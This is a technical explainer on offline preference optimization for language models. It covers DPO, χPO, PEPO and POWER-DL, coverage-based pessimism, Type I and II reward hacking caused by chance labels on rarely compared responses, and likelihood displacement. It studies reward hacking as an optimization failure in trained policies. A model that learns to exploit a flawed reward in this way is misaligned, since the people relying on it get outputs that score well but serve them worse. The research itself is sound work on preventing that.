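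A χ² penalty produces pessimism without computing an error bar for each response. For any β, √C · ε is at most βC/2 + ε²/(2β), so

true average reward ≥ learned average reward − (β/2) C(π) − ε²/(2β).

Maximizing the learned reward minus (β/2) C(π) therefore maximizes a lower bound on the true reward, up to a constant. Comparing the resulting policy with π* gives a shortfall of at most

√C(π*) · ε + (β/2) C(π*) + ε²/(2β).

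The middle term is the loss from caution, which rises with β, and the last term is the loss from overoptimization, which falls with β. Their sum is smallest at β = ε/√C(π*), where it equals 2ε√C(π*). With ε = 0.01 and C(π*) = 4, the shortfall is at most 0.04, however badly the data cover other policies.

### From DPO to χPO

Huang and colleagues turned this idea into an offline loss called χPO (χ² preference optimization). Writing z for π_θ(y)/π_ref(y), DPO's implicit reward is β log z. χPO replaces it with

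β (z + log z)

and otherwise keeps the DPO loss, apart from clipping each margin to lie between −2R and 2R, where true rewards run from 0 to R. The z comes from the χ² penalty and the log z from a KL penalty. The KL part is there for a technical reason. Under a χ² penalty alone, the best policy can give some responses exactly zero probability, and the formula that recovers the reward from the policy then fails.

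The extra z tightens the limit on how much the best policy can raise a response's probability. Some response must have a ratio z of at most 1, since the ratios average to 1 under π_ref. No reward exceeds that response's reward by more than R, so the largest ratio satisfies z + log z ≤ 1 + R/β and cannot exceed 1 + R/β. The same argument for a KL penalty gives log z ≤ R/β, or z ≤ exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on z is 11 under the mixed penalty and about 22,000 under KL. A response with a reference probability of one in a million can therefore reach 0.0011% under the mixed penalty and 2.2% under KL. The tighter limit applies only to increases, since either penalty lets a response become about exp(R/β) times less likely.

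The χPO loss also depends on the size of the two trained probabilities, not only on their ratio. In the worked pair from the derivation of DPO, with β = 0.1, trained probabilities of (0.03, 0.01) and (0.015, 0.005) give the same DPO loss. Under χPO, halving both probabilities raises the loss from 0.553 to 0.580.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

With a suitable β, χPO's average true reward falls short of any policy π* by at most a constant times

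V · exp(2R) · √(C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n).

Here n is the number of comparisons, |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. V is the largest difference in implicit reward between any two responses under any of those policies. The suitable β depends on C(π*), which nobody knows in advance. Choosing β without using C(π*) gives a weaker bound, which contains C(π*) instead of its square root.

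The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, compared responses drawn from π_ref, and a model that can represent the best policy under the mixed penalty. It also depends heavily on V being moderate. For example, a policy might give 96% of its probability to a response that has a probability of one in a million under π_ref. At β = 1, the implicit reward of that response is 13.8 under DPO's formula but about 960,000 under χPO's, so any plausible limit on V excludes the policy.

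The χPO loss clips margins only on compared pairs, so, like DPO's loss, it does not impose that limit on responses outside the data. Huang and colleagues argue that the assumption is mild in principle, since the best policy satisfies it with V = 2R, but they acknowledge that enforcing it could require checking every pair of responses for every policy. χPO's guarantee therefore relies on a cap, as Song and colleagues' guarantee for RLHF does.

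### A gamble that the data cannot settle

The paper's main example has one prompt and four responses. The safe response y0 has a reward of 1/2 and a reference probability of 1/2. One of y1 and y2 has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 0, and each has a reference probability of 1/(2n). y3 has a reward of 0 and the remaining reference probability. The learner knows all this except which of y1 and y2 has the reward of 1.

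With n comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither y1 nor y2 appears. Both possibilities then fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one. Suppose y1 is good but the learner treats y2 as good. For n = 1,000, the two methods' exact solutions are as follows, with the shortfall measured against always giving y0.

| β | DPO: share of y0 | DPO: shortfall | χPO: share of y0 | χPO: shortfall |
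|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4% | 0.48 | 99% | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 87% | 0.07 | 96% | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 91% | 0.04 | 79% | 0.10 |

Both methods use the same wrong reward. At β = 0.05, DPO puts nearly all its probability on y2, while χPO gives it about 0.5%. DPO also cuts the probability of y0 from 50% to 4%, although y0 is the best response in the data. At β = 0.2, χPO does worse than DPO because its penalty is too strong to let enough probability move from y3 to y0. With the best β for each, the shortfall is about 0.03 for DPO and 0.003 for χPO.

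Huang and colleagues show that tuning β cannot fix DPO in general by adding a second prompt, on which y0 is only slightly better than the alternatives. A β large enough to prevent the error on the first prompt is too large to learn the small difference on the second. They prove that, with constant probability, DPO's shortfall is at least log 2 / (16 log n) at every β, where n is the number of comparisons. Increasing n from a thousand to a million only halves this lower bound, whereas χPO's bound, which shrinks like 1/√n, falls by a factor of about 32.

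DPO+SFT, which adds a supervised fine-tuning loss to DPO and is also meant to be pessimistic, fails on the same example. Its derivation starts with the policy that has the best worst-case value over all plausible reward functions. In the example this policy would choose y0, since y1 and y2 could each be worthless. The derivation then reverses the order, finding a worst-case reward function first and the best policy for it second. This is valid if the set of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. The average here values y1 and y2 at 1/2 each, which removes the reason to gamble on either. But the set contains only the two extremes, and the added loss is the same for both, so DPO+SFT may return the policy that bets on y2. The reward functions that a neural network can represent do not form a convex set either, so the existing guarantees for DPO+SFT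 do not apply to language models.

### Results on summarization and elsewhere

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o compared the trained model's summaries of 512 posts with those in the dataset. Each win rate is an average over three seeds, with its standard error.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
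| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

In a two-epoch run, DPO peaked after about half an epoch and then declined, while χPO kept improving and leveled off during the second epoch. χPO is more robust to long training and a small β, but its peak was not meaningfully higher, and it still lost 8 points between the second and fourth epochs at β = 0.05.

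Comparing the methods at equal β also favors χPO because its penalty is stronger, and its KL divergence was in fact much lower. The researchers also tuned two extra settings for χPO. For numerical stability, they allowed a version that replaces z with its fourth root. Five of the six results in the table use this version, and only the two-epoch result at β = 0.05 uses the full χ² penalty. They also capped the ratio term at e^20, or about 500 million, far above the ratios that the theory permits. The experiment therefore supports penalizing large ratios more heavily than KL does, but it barely tests the χ² penalty itself.

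Evidence from other kinds of reinforcement learning is mixed. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared penalties in five environments where agents can exploit a flawed reward. The χ² penalty often did better than the KL penalty even when each used its best coefficient, so scale does not fully explain its advantage there. The paper reports a similar advantage in RLHF.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested, in four small grid games, whether any penalty weight would rank an agent trained on the true reward above both a safe agent and an agent that had learned to exploit the reward. For one type of agent, KL and the square root of χ² gave identical results: a suitable weight existed in all ten runs of one game and in no run of the other three. For another type, the χ² version succeeded more often than KL in two games and less often in one, and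 both failed in the fourth. A penalty on distance from a safe policy cannot distinguish an exploit from an improvement at the same distance, whichever divergence is used.

### Missing information or the wrong algorithm

If the dataset lacks the information needed to avoid overoptimization, no change of loss can help. Huang and colleagues ask whether the data lack this information or existing algorithms fail to use it. They conclude that the problem is largely the algorithm, because χPO uses the same comparisons as DPO and has a single-policy guarantee that DPO lacks.

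Missing information still limits what any algorithm can achieve. In the four-response example, no algorithm could reliably match a policy that always gives the good gamble, because that policy's coverage coefficient is 2n. But a better algorithm can detect that the gamble is untested and fall back on y0.

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that observe noisy rewards, and extends the results to pairwise comparisons. It proves that when success is measured by the KL-regularized objective, any algorithm needs, in the worst case, an amount of data that grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy. It also gives a KL-based algorithm that needs only single-policy coverage and subtracts an error bar from each estimated reward before applying the usual formula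 for the optimal policy. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) obtains a similar result for forward KL, again with a pessimistic algorithm.

These results show that a KL penalty works well alongside pessimism, even though it fails as a substitute for it. Zhao and colleagues find that with a χ² penalty, the amount of data needed doesn't depend on coverage, even without explicit pessimism. But they measure success by the χ²-penalized objective, which is an easier target because the penalty keeps both the optimal and learned policies close to π_ref.

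The optimistic answer also depends on the Bradley-Terry model. If preferences don't follow that model, there may be no best response, so theorists look for a minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee for this goal, meaning one that requires the data to cover only a minimax winner. They construct two problems in which the data cover a minimax winner well, with a probability ratio of at most 2, and show that every algorithm does badly on at least one of them, however large the dataset.

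In a small example, the reference policy gives y1 and y2 half the time each and never gives y3, and annotators are evenly split between y1 and y2. In one possible world, y1 beats y3 75% of the time and y3 always beats y2. In the other, y1 and y2 are swapped. The data look the same in both worlds, but always giving y1 is a minimax winner in the first and always giving y2 is one in the second. The best hedge gives each response a third of the time, and in either world some response still beats it 58% of the time. This could not happen under the Bradley-Terry model, because two evenly matched responses would do equally well against y3.

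### Data from other models

The guarantee for χPO and Zhao and colleagues' analysis both assume that the compared responses come from π_ref. Barla and colleagues object that this is often false in practice. In UltraFeedback, for example, some responses come from proprietary models whose output probabilities developers can't obtain. In such cases, a small ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) doesn't indicate that annotators have evaluated the response y.

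They demonstrate the problem with an example of three responses, of which the second is best. The data are drawn with probabilities (0.04, 0.93, 0.03), so they cover the second response well. χPO outperforms DPO when π_ref matches this distribution, but fails when π_ref is (0.00025, 0.00025, 0.9995). The policy that always gives the second response has a true coverage coefficient of 1.08, but a coefficient of 4,000 when computed with π_ref, so χPO penalizes the response that the data support best.

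Their alternative, PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization), estimates uncertainty from disagreement between models. It works in three steps:

1. Split the comparisons into L separate subsets.
2. Train a DPO-style model on each subset. The models share one frozen network and differ only in small LoRA matrices, so the ensemble needs little extra memory.
3. Give each response the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. (The exact version first puts the models on a common scale.)

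Suppose three models give three responses probabilities of (0.50, 0.20, 0.30), (0.65, 0.33, 0.02) and (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). Taking the lowest probability for each response gives (0.50, 0.20, 0.02), which rescales to about (0.69, 0.28, 0.03). The third response gets about 3%, whereas averaging the models would give it 14%. The models differ on the third response because each was trained on few comparisons involving it, regardless of which model wrote the responses.

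Each model also learns from pessimistic win rates. In the theoretical version, a response that won k of m comparisons counts as having won k of m + 2. Three wins out of four become 50%, while 75 out of 100 become 73.5%, so the correction is large only where data are scarce. The chance that all L models still overestimate a given preference is at most exp(−2L/7).

Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for PEPO that requires no knowledge of the data's source or of C(π*). But the proof covers only the tabular setting, in which each response has its own parameter, and the amount of data required grows with the square of the number of possible responses. The required number of models in the ensemble also grows with the number of responses. For one prompt and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem requires 19 models with three possible responses and about 3,800 with 10^235, while the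 experiments used two to four.

Those experiments used the same UltraFeedback setup in which DPO's win rate rose and then fell. Each figure is the win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2 at the method's best epoch.

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO+SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% ± 1.5 | 70.7% ± 1.6 | 69.7% ± 1.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% ± 1.2 | 82.8% ± 1.3 | 72.4% ± 1.6 |

PEPO's win rate rose and then leveled off, unlike DPO's, with an ensemble of three models for Llama and two for the 7B models. Larger ensembles did worse on the 7B models because each member had less data.

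Pessimism may not be the only reason for the stability. With three subsets, each member makes only a third as many updates per epoch as DPO, so PEPO's curve also reflects less training. Combining several models can also improve answers for reasons other than pessimism. A control that averaged the same models instead of taking the minimum would separate these effects. The main runs used a single seed, and the errors in the table reflect variation across prompts.

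PEPO needs more compute to generate responses. Sampling exactly from the combined policy means proposing whole responses and rejecting most of them, and the acceptance rate fell towards zero as training went on. One evaluation took about 80 hours on an A100 GPU, so the reported results come from an approximation that takes the minimum at each token, which needed about 1.25 hours. PEPO also produces a rule for combining models, not a single set of weights that developers could train further. Barla and colleagues leave open whether any DPO-like method can have a single-policy guarantee for general policy classes when the source of the data is unknown.

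## Labelling noise on rarely compared responses

Pessimism is meant for responses whose quality is uncertain from the data, and much of that uncertainty comes from labels decided by chance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response whose reward is lower by 1 still wins a single comparison 27% of the time. Its chance of winning a majority is less than 3% over ten comparisons and less than one in a million over a hundred. Where comparisons are rare, the policy will learn some false preferences even if every annotator is honest and the Bradley-Terry model is correct.

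*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) sorts the resulting errors into two types. In Type I reward hacking, a poor response with few comparisons looks good by chance, and training promotes it. In Type II reward hacking, a good response with few comparisons looks poor by chance, and training degrades a model that already favored it.

Both types require a mismatch between a model and the data. In Type I, the learned model ends up writing responses that annotators rarely compared, while in Type II the initial model already writes good responses that the dataset rarely contains. Developers who train on other models' responses face both mismatches, but theories of offline reinforcement learning usually start from a dataset alone, with no initial model, so they deal only with the first.

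### A poor response that wins once

The instance for Type I comes from *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024), which used it to show how an explicit reward model fails. Response y1 has a true reward of 1, and y2 and y3 have true rewards of 0. Each of N comparisons is between y1 and y3 with probability 1/N, and otherwise between y1 and y2. Rashidinejad and Tian give the policy a score θ between 0 and 1 for each response and make the response's probability proportional to exp(θ). The reference policy is uniform.

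1. The best policy in this class has scores of (1, 0, 0). It gives y1 a probability of e/(e + 2), so its average reward is 0.576.
2. The chance that exactly one comparison involves y3 is (1 − 1/N)^(N−1), which is never below 1/e. In that case y3 wins with probability 1/(1 + e). The chance of both events is therefore at least 1/(e(1 + e)), or about 0.10.
3. Now y3 has won its only comparison. Raising θ3 always lowers the DPO loss, whatever the value of β, so θ3 goes to its limit of 1.
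4. Since θ1 is at most 1 and θ2 is at least 0, the probability of y1 is at most e/(2e + 1), or 0.422. The average reward is then at least 0.154 below the best.

The last step doesn't depend on the labels for comparisons between y1 and y2. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the instance changes with N so that y3 always gets one comparison on average.

The table shows the policies that minimize the DPO loss when N is large and y1 wins 73% of its comparisons with y2, as their rewards imply.

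| Policy | Probabilities (y1, y2, y3) | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.33 | 0 |
| Best in class | (0.58, 0.21, 0.21) | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| DPO, β = 1 or less | (0.42, 0.16, 0.42) | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| DPO, β = 2 | (0.31, 0.19, 0.51) | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| DPO, β = 10 | (0.23, 0.21, 0.56) | 0.23 | 0.11 |

A larger β makes the result worse. It narrows the gap between y1 and y2, which hundreds of labels support, but doesn't change the score of y3, because y3 won every comparison it appeared in. All three DPO policies are also closer to the reference policy than the best policy is, so any KL limit strict enough to exclude them would also exclude the best policy. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, regardless of how many comparisons support the move.

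With β at 1 or less, DPO still improves on the reference policy despite the false label, so a shortfall of 0.15 from the best policy doesn't necessarily mean that training did harm. At β = 10, IPO barely moves from the reference policy, and its average reward in this instance is 0.330. If the false label had been correct, the reward would have been 0.341, still 0.23 short of the best policy's. The false label therefore accounts for very little of IPO's shortfall at large β, most of which comes from failing to learn from the correct labels.

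### A good response that loses once

For Type II, the good response must be the one that is rarely compared. Suppose the rewards are the same, but the initial model is already the best policy, with probabilities of (0.58, 0.21, 0.21). Nearly all comparisons are between y2 and y3, which are equally bad, and only one is between y1 and y2. y1 again has a 27% chance of losing that comparison.

If y1 loses, lowering θ1 always reduces the DPO loss, so θ1 falls from 1 to 0. With the other two scores at 0, this alone would lower the average reward from 0.576 to 1/3. But the false label also raises y2's score, and y3's score rises with it because the comparisons between y2 and y3 keep their scores equal. The exact solution gives the three responses probabilities of (0.16, 0.42, 0.42) at every β, for an average reward of 0.16. A single chance label therefore reduces the average reward by almost three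 quarters, with a KL divergence of only 0.38 nats.

Adding a supervised fine-tuning term, as DPO+SFT does, cannot prevent this, because the term raises the probability of responses that won a comparison and y1 has never won one. Ordinary pessimism doesn't help either, because it penalizes responses with few comparisons, such as y1.

IPO does better when β is large, because its loss has a finite target for the change in log ratio. At β = 1, the false label moves the log ratio between y1 and y2 by 0.5, and the average reward falls to 0.45. At β = 10, the log ratio moves by 0.05 and the reward falls only to 0.56. The reference policy protects a good response here, but the same large β keeps IPO from learning much in the Type I instance.

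### Which methods the propositions cover

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that such instances exist for every dataset size of at least two comparisons for Type I (Proposition 1) and at least three for Type II (Proposition 2). In Proposition 1, the best responses make up more than half of the compared responses, and the best policy has a bounded KL divergence from the reference, so neither poor data on the good response nor a distant target causes the failure. Proposition 2 starts from the best policy in the class. In both, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the loss occurs with probability at least 1/(e(1 + e)).

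| Method | Type I: falls short by more than 0.15 | Type II: falls short by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | any β | any β |
| IPO | any β | β up to 1 |
| SimPO | any β | any β |
| χPO | β up to 1/3 | β up to 1 |
| DPO+SFT | not covered | any β and any weight on the added term |

The entry for χPO does not contradict its single-policy guarantee, because that guarantee requires the compared responses to come from π_ref. In the Type I instance, π_ref would generate y3 a third of the time, but the dataset contains it about once, which is the mismatch Barla and colleagues described. Rashidinejad and Tian acknowledge the condition in the version of their paper published in 2025, but call it restrictive because it rules out existing datasets collected from other models. More generally, they claim only that a small KL divergence from the initial model does not provide enough pessimism to prevent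 Type I.

### Comparison with earlier failure proofs

Rashidinejad and Tian argue that their Type I result is stronger than earlier ones because its setting is closer to practice. They say that Azar and colleagues rely on unbounded rewards, and Song and colleagues on events whose probability approaches zero. They object that the failure Huang and colleagues describe requires changing the parameters of responses that received no samples, which gradient training would not do.

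Each of these criticisms is only partly right. The true rewards in the new instances are bounded, which is an improvement on a preference that is certain. But DPO still fails because of the effect that Azar and colleagues described, in which a unanimous record (here, a single label) removes the influence of β. The limit on the scores only stops that effect early. The criticism of Huang and colleagues holds if every response has its own parameter, but in a neural network, training on one response changes the probabilities of others, including some that nobody compared. In Song and colleagues' second counterexample, the probability of one response under π_ref approaches zero, and in a language model nearly every response is that rare.

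The new instances make two simplifications. They limit scores to between 0 and 1, so no response can be more than 2.7 times as likely as another. This makes the stated loss conservative in one way, since without the limit y3 would end up with nearly all the probability. But they also give every response a separate score, so no other comparison can correct the chance label. One odd label would probably have little effect on a language model trained on thousands of similar summaries. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with flipped labels, training seemed to pool evidence across pairs, which suggests the same.

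The guaranteed loss is also small on average. A 10% chance of losing 0.15 is an expected loss of about 0.015 on a scale of 0 to 1, and the expected loss for Type II is about 0.01.

More data would solve the problem if the mix of comparisons stayed fixed as the dataset grew, because the fitted rewards would then converge to the true ones, a standard result that Zhu and colleagues restate. If y3 appeared in 1% of comparisons, a dataset of 10,000 would compare it about a hundred times and the problem would practically disappear. The failure persists only if some responses are still compared just a few times as the dataset grows. Zhu and colleagues defend this assumption as a model of high-dimensional problems, in which the number of samples is comparable to the number of things to learn and some of those things get little coverage. They add that with more than three responses, the chance of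 an arbitrarily large error can approach 1. Preference datasets for language models fit this high-dimensional model fairly well, because each new prompt brings new responses and most pairs have only one or a few labels.

### From one false label to a decline

The propositions describe where training ends, but the decline to be explained follows an initial rise. A false label on a rare response can also produce this pattern. Zhu and colleagues prove that after one gradient step from equal scores, the difference between two responses' scores is proportional to the difference in their wins minus losses. With 1,000 comparisons in the Type I instance, y1's wins exceed its losses by about 460, and y3's by one. The score of y3 therefore hardly changes early in training, and stopping then acts as a form of pessimism.

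If training continues with β = 1, a learning rate of 1 and no limit on the scores, the average reward rises from 0.33 to 0.50 within about ten full-dataset steps, as the model learns that y1 beats y2. Meanwhile, the score of y3 rises slowly because its single label keeps pushing it up. It overtakes the score of y1 after about 600 steps, when the average reward has fallen to 0.42. After about 1,300 steps the policy is worse than the reference, and the average reward keeps falling towards zero.

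The error would barely lower held-out accuracy, because the faulty policy misranks only y1 and y3, which make up one held-out pair in a thousand. This agrees with He and colleagues' finding that held-out accuracy kept improving while the win rate fell.

But this mechanism's timing does not fit some of the main evidence. In the calculation, the false label takes about 60 times as long to overtake y1 as the model takes to learn the common preference. In the Pythia runs with a small β, quality peaked within the first quarter of an epoch, before the model had trained on any label twice. Shared parameters could speed up the process, but labels that are wrong by chance push those parameters in different directions, so their effects tend to cancel. Chance errors could more plausibly explain declines over several epochs, such as those in Barla and colleagues' runs on UltraFeedback.

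Experiments with explicit reward models show more directly that label noise matters. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) used one reward model as the true standard and trained others on 10,000 to 80,000 preference examples derived from it. It then sampled several responses from a language model and kept the one that a trained reward model scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, the true reward of the chosen response could rise and then fall. The fall was more pronounced when the labels were noisy and when the reward model had less data, as the chance-label explanation predicts. It could also occur without label noise, so noise makes the problem worse but is not its only cause. These experiments used separate reward models and trained no policy, so they support the statistical argument but do not test offline losses.

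### POWER and dynamic labels

Rashidinejad and Tian designed a method with one part for each type of error. The first part, POWER, drops the reference policy, divides log-probabilities by response length, and adds a supervised fine-tuning term on the preferred responses, with weight η. This term comes from the same kind of worst-case derivation as the one in DPO+SFT.

In the Type I instance, the false label pushes θ3 up with a force of at most 1, in suitable units. The added term pulls probabilities towards the frequencies with which responses win. y3 wins once in N comparisons, but even the best policy in the class gives it a probability of 1/(e + 2), or 21%. The term therefore pushes θ3 down with a force of η(N/(e + 2) − 1). The downward force is greater if

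η > (e + 2) / (N − (e + 2)),

which is about 0.005 for 1,000 comparisons. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that POWER then returns the best policy. In the Type II instance, they prove that it falls short by more than 0.2 whatever the settings, because y1 never wins and the added term gives it no support.

The second part, called dynamic labels, is meant to keep the initial model's preferences where there is little data. Each label l starts at 1 and moves during training towards the value at which the pair's gradient would be zero. If a pair has only one label, that value is σ(d), the model's current estimate of the probability that the labelled winner is better. Here d is the score gap between winner and loser. Each step then changes d by α · m · (l − σ(d)), where α is the learning rate and m is the pair's share of all comparisons, and moves the label a fraction γ of the way towards σ(d).

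Suppose the initial model gives the labelled winner a 27% chance of being better, so d starts at −1. With α = 1, γ = 0.01 and m = 0.001, the label fades before it has much effect, and d ends at about −0.93. If instead a pair makes up almost the whole dataset and one response won 73% of the comparisons, the model learns faster than the label fades. In that case d rises from 0 to about 0.95, close to the value of 1 that corresponds to a 73% win rate.

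Zhu and colleagues had earlier used a similar rule for reward models, replacing labels step by step with the model's predictions. Their method keeps the rewards for rarely compared responses close to equal. To address Type II, the newer method instead preserves the initial model's ranking of those responses.

The combined method, POWER-DL, was tested with Llama-3-8B in four settings. The "base" settings use existing pairs, about 7,000 from HelpSteer2 or 61,000 from UltraFeedback. In the "instruct" settings, the initial model generates five or ten responses to each prompt, and a reward model picks the best and worst. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

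| Setting | Initial | DPO | DPO+SFT | SimPO | POWER | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, base | 8.0 | 18.5 | 18.3 | 25.4 | 29.6 | 31.5 |
| HelpSteer2, instruct | 33.4 | 40.9 | 39.9 | 43.2 | 43.5 | 47.2 |
| UltraFeedback, base | 4.8 | 22.5 | 19.1 | 24.4 | 23.7 | 27.0 |
| UltraFeedback, instruct | 33.4 | 44.2 | 46.0 | 43.2 | 46.9 | 49.0 |

POWER-DL has the highest score in every row, but it is much less clear that it wins because it prevents the two types of error. POWER differs from DPO in several ways, and SimPO, which also divides by length and has no reference policy, achieves a good part of the same gain in the base settings. Adding only a supervised term to DPO lowered the score in three of four settings, although such a term protects POWER in the Type I instance.

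Comparing POWER with POWER-DL isolates the effect of the dynamic labels, which added between 2.0 and 3.6 points. If they worked by protecting good responses from chance labels, the gains should be largest where the data come from other models. On UltraFeedback the gain was indeed larger in the base setting, at 3.3 points against 2.0. On HelpSteer2 it was larger in the instruct setting, at 3.6 against 2.0, even though the initial model wrote those responses and a reward model labelled the best and worst of ten, so chance should have had little effect on the labels. The instruct model may have more to lose because it is stronger, but this would not explain the HelpSteer2 result, since UltraFeedback should then show the same pattern.

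The language-model experiments also depart from the theory. In the theory, the rule depends on how often annotators compared each pair and how often each response won. The experiments treat every pair as having one unanimous label, so the rule has no measure of coverage. It replaces every label with the model's own prediction at the same rate, and any distinction between well-covered and poorly covered responses must come from how quickly the network fits them. Dynamic labels could therefore help only because they weaken all gradients late in training, much as stopping early would.

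Rashidinejad and Tian also report that POWER-DL preserves or improves other abilities, with gains of up to 7.0 points in mathematics and 12.8 in truthfulness. These gains need checking because, in the UltraFeedback base setting, the scores printed for POWER-DL are identical to those for ROPO, a different method, which suggests a copying error.

DPO beat the initial model in all four settings, so the average scores show no deterioration for POWER-DL to prevent. Final scores are also weak evidence about reward hacking, because a method can score higher by learning more from good labels. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), which studies training against an explicit reward model, uses a stricter criterion, under which reward hacking is present when an outside benchmark falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. One could track an offline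 method's implicit reward against a benchmark in the same way, and compare responses that appear in many similar pairs with those that do not.

### Chance, coverage and the wrong target

Explanations of reward hacking have more often blamed one of two causes other than labelling noise. One is that a policy moves to behavior outside the range where its reward was reliable. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, defines reward hacking along these lines, as pursuing a proxy that is sound within one distribution of behavior and doing worse on the true objective outside it. The other is misspecification, where the reward measures the wrong thing. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) traces reward hacking to the difficulty of writing a reward function that fully captures what people want.

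*Sail into the Headwind* divides the subject differently, by the direction of the error. An unreliable reward estimate can be too high (Type I) or too low (Type II). Both types assume that annotators' preferences follow the true reward. Both also concern responses that annotators did compare, and in the two instances the initial model writes those responses often. They are therefore out of distribution relative to the dataset, where they are rare, but not relative to the initial model's usual behavior. Marking down every rarely compared response prevents Type I but makes Type II worse, while keeping the initial model's ranking prevents Type II but preserves any mistakes in that ranking. The right balance depends on how good the initial model is compared with the data, which is why POWER-DL has separate settings for the two remedies.

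New labels also affect each cause differently. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. Ten labels on such a pair might favor either answer, but a thousand will almost always favor the longer one, and the model will learn that preference more firmly as the data grow. More labels on the same responses therefore remove chance errors but not this bias. They help with responses nobody compared only if the model can generalize from the ones it has seen.

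Fitting chance labels is close to overfitting, which Lambert, in a lecture on RLHF, describes as memorizing training examples. A false label on a rare response can cause both overfitting and overoptimization, since the model memorizes the label and the policy then acts on it. Zhu and colleagues attribute both effects to the variance of the preference labels, but allow that bias may also contribute. Rashidinejad and Tian leave the interaction between statistical error and misspecification to future work. That interaction could matter a great deal in practice, because a shared bias, such as a preference for longer responses, pushes every pair the same way and does not average out when a network combines evidence from many pairs.

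## Which solution gradient training reaches

Many policies can have the same offline loss, but a training run starts at the reference policy and ends at only one of them. Each step raises the margins of a few compared pairs. Because the same weights determine the probabilities of all responses, the step also changes the probabilities of other responses, and it can make the preferred responses less likely.

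### The gradient of one pair

For a single pair, the DPO loss is −log σ(m), where m is the margin. Its derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m), and m depends on the weights only through the two trained log-probabilities. The gradient of the loss is therefore

−β σ(−m) · (g_w − g_l),

where g_w and g_l are the gradients of log π_θ(y_w) and log π_θ(y_l) with respect to the weights. A small step with learning rate η moves the weights by ηβσ(−m) · (g_w − g_l). If g is the gradient of log π_θ(y) for any response y, compared or not, the step changes log π_θ(y) by approximately

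ηβσ(−m) · (g · g_w − g · g_l).

An unseen response therefore becomes more likely if its gradient overlaps more with the preferred response's gradient than with the dispreferred one's, regardless of its quality.

The same formula gives the change for the preferred response, which is proportional to ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l. If g_w · g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖², the preferred response becomes less likely. Suppose a model has two weights, with g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1). The step points along (−1, −1) and lowers log π_θ(y_w) by 1 unit and log π_θ(y_l) by 3, so the margin rises although both responses become less likely. The preferred response can lose probability only when g_l is longer than g_w, and the log-probability of the dispreferred response then always falls further.

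Every step is a combination of such differences, g_w − g_l. As long as the weights stay close enough to their starting point for these gradients to remain roughly constant, plain gradient descent never moves in a direction that leaves all the margins unchanged. It therefore finds the smallest weight change that produces a given set of margins. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses this approximation to show that, under a standard assumption for such results, the direction of the weight change converges to the maximum-margin solution over long training. This solution makes the smallest margin in the dataset as large as possible for a weight change of a given length.

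This identifies which solution training reaches in an idealized case, but a small weight change is not evidence that unseen responses are good. The approximation becomes less reliable as log ratios grow into the hundreds. Common optimizers such as Adam also rescale the step for each weight, which changes the solution.

### Likelihood displacement with one prompt and one token

Earlier work attributed likelihood displacement to limited model capacity, interactions between many training examples or tokens, or the supervised fine-tuning before DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that none of these is necessary. They used prompts that ask the model whether it agrees with a statement, with a preferred and a dispreferred one-word answer. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows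 the preferred token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure"; Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | another form of "no"; Yes |
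| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no"; yes, Yeah |

The largest fall in the table is harmless, because lowercase "yes" means the same as "Yes". Razin and colleagues call such cases benign. They call displacement catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse responses, as when training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" makes it answer "Yes". They found similar results with IPO, and with base models that had no supervised fine-tuning.

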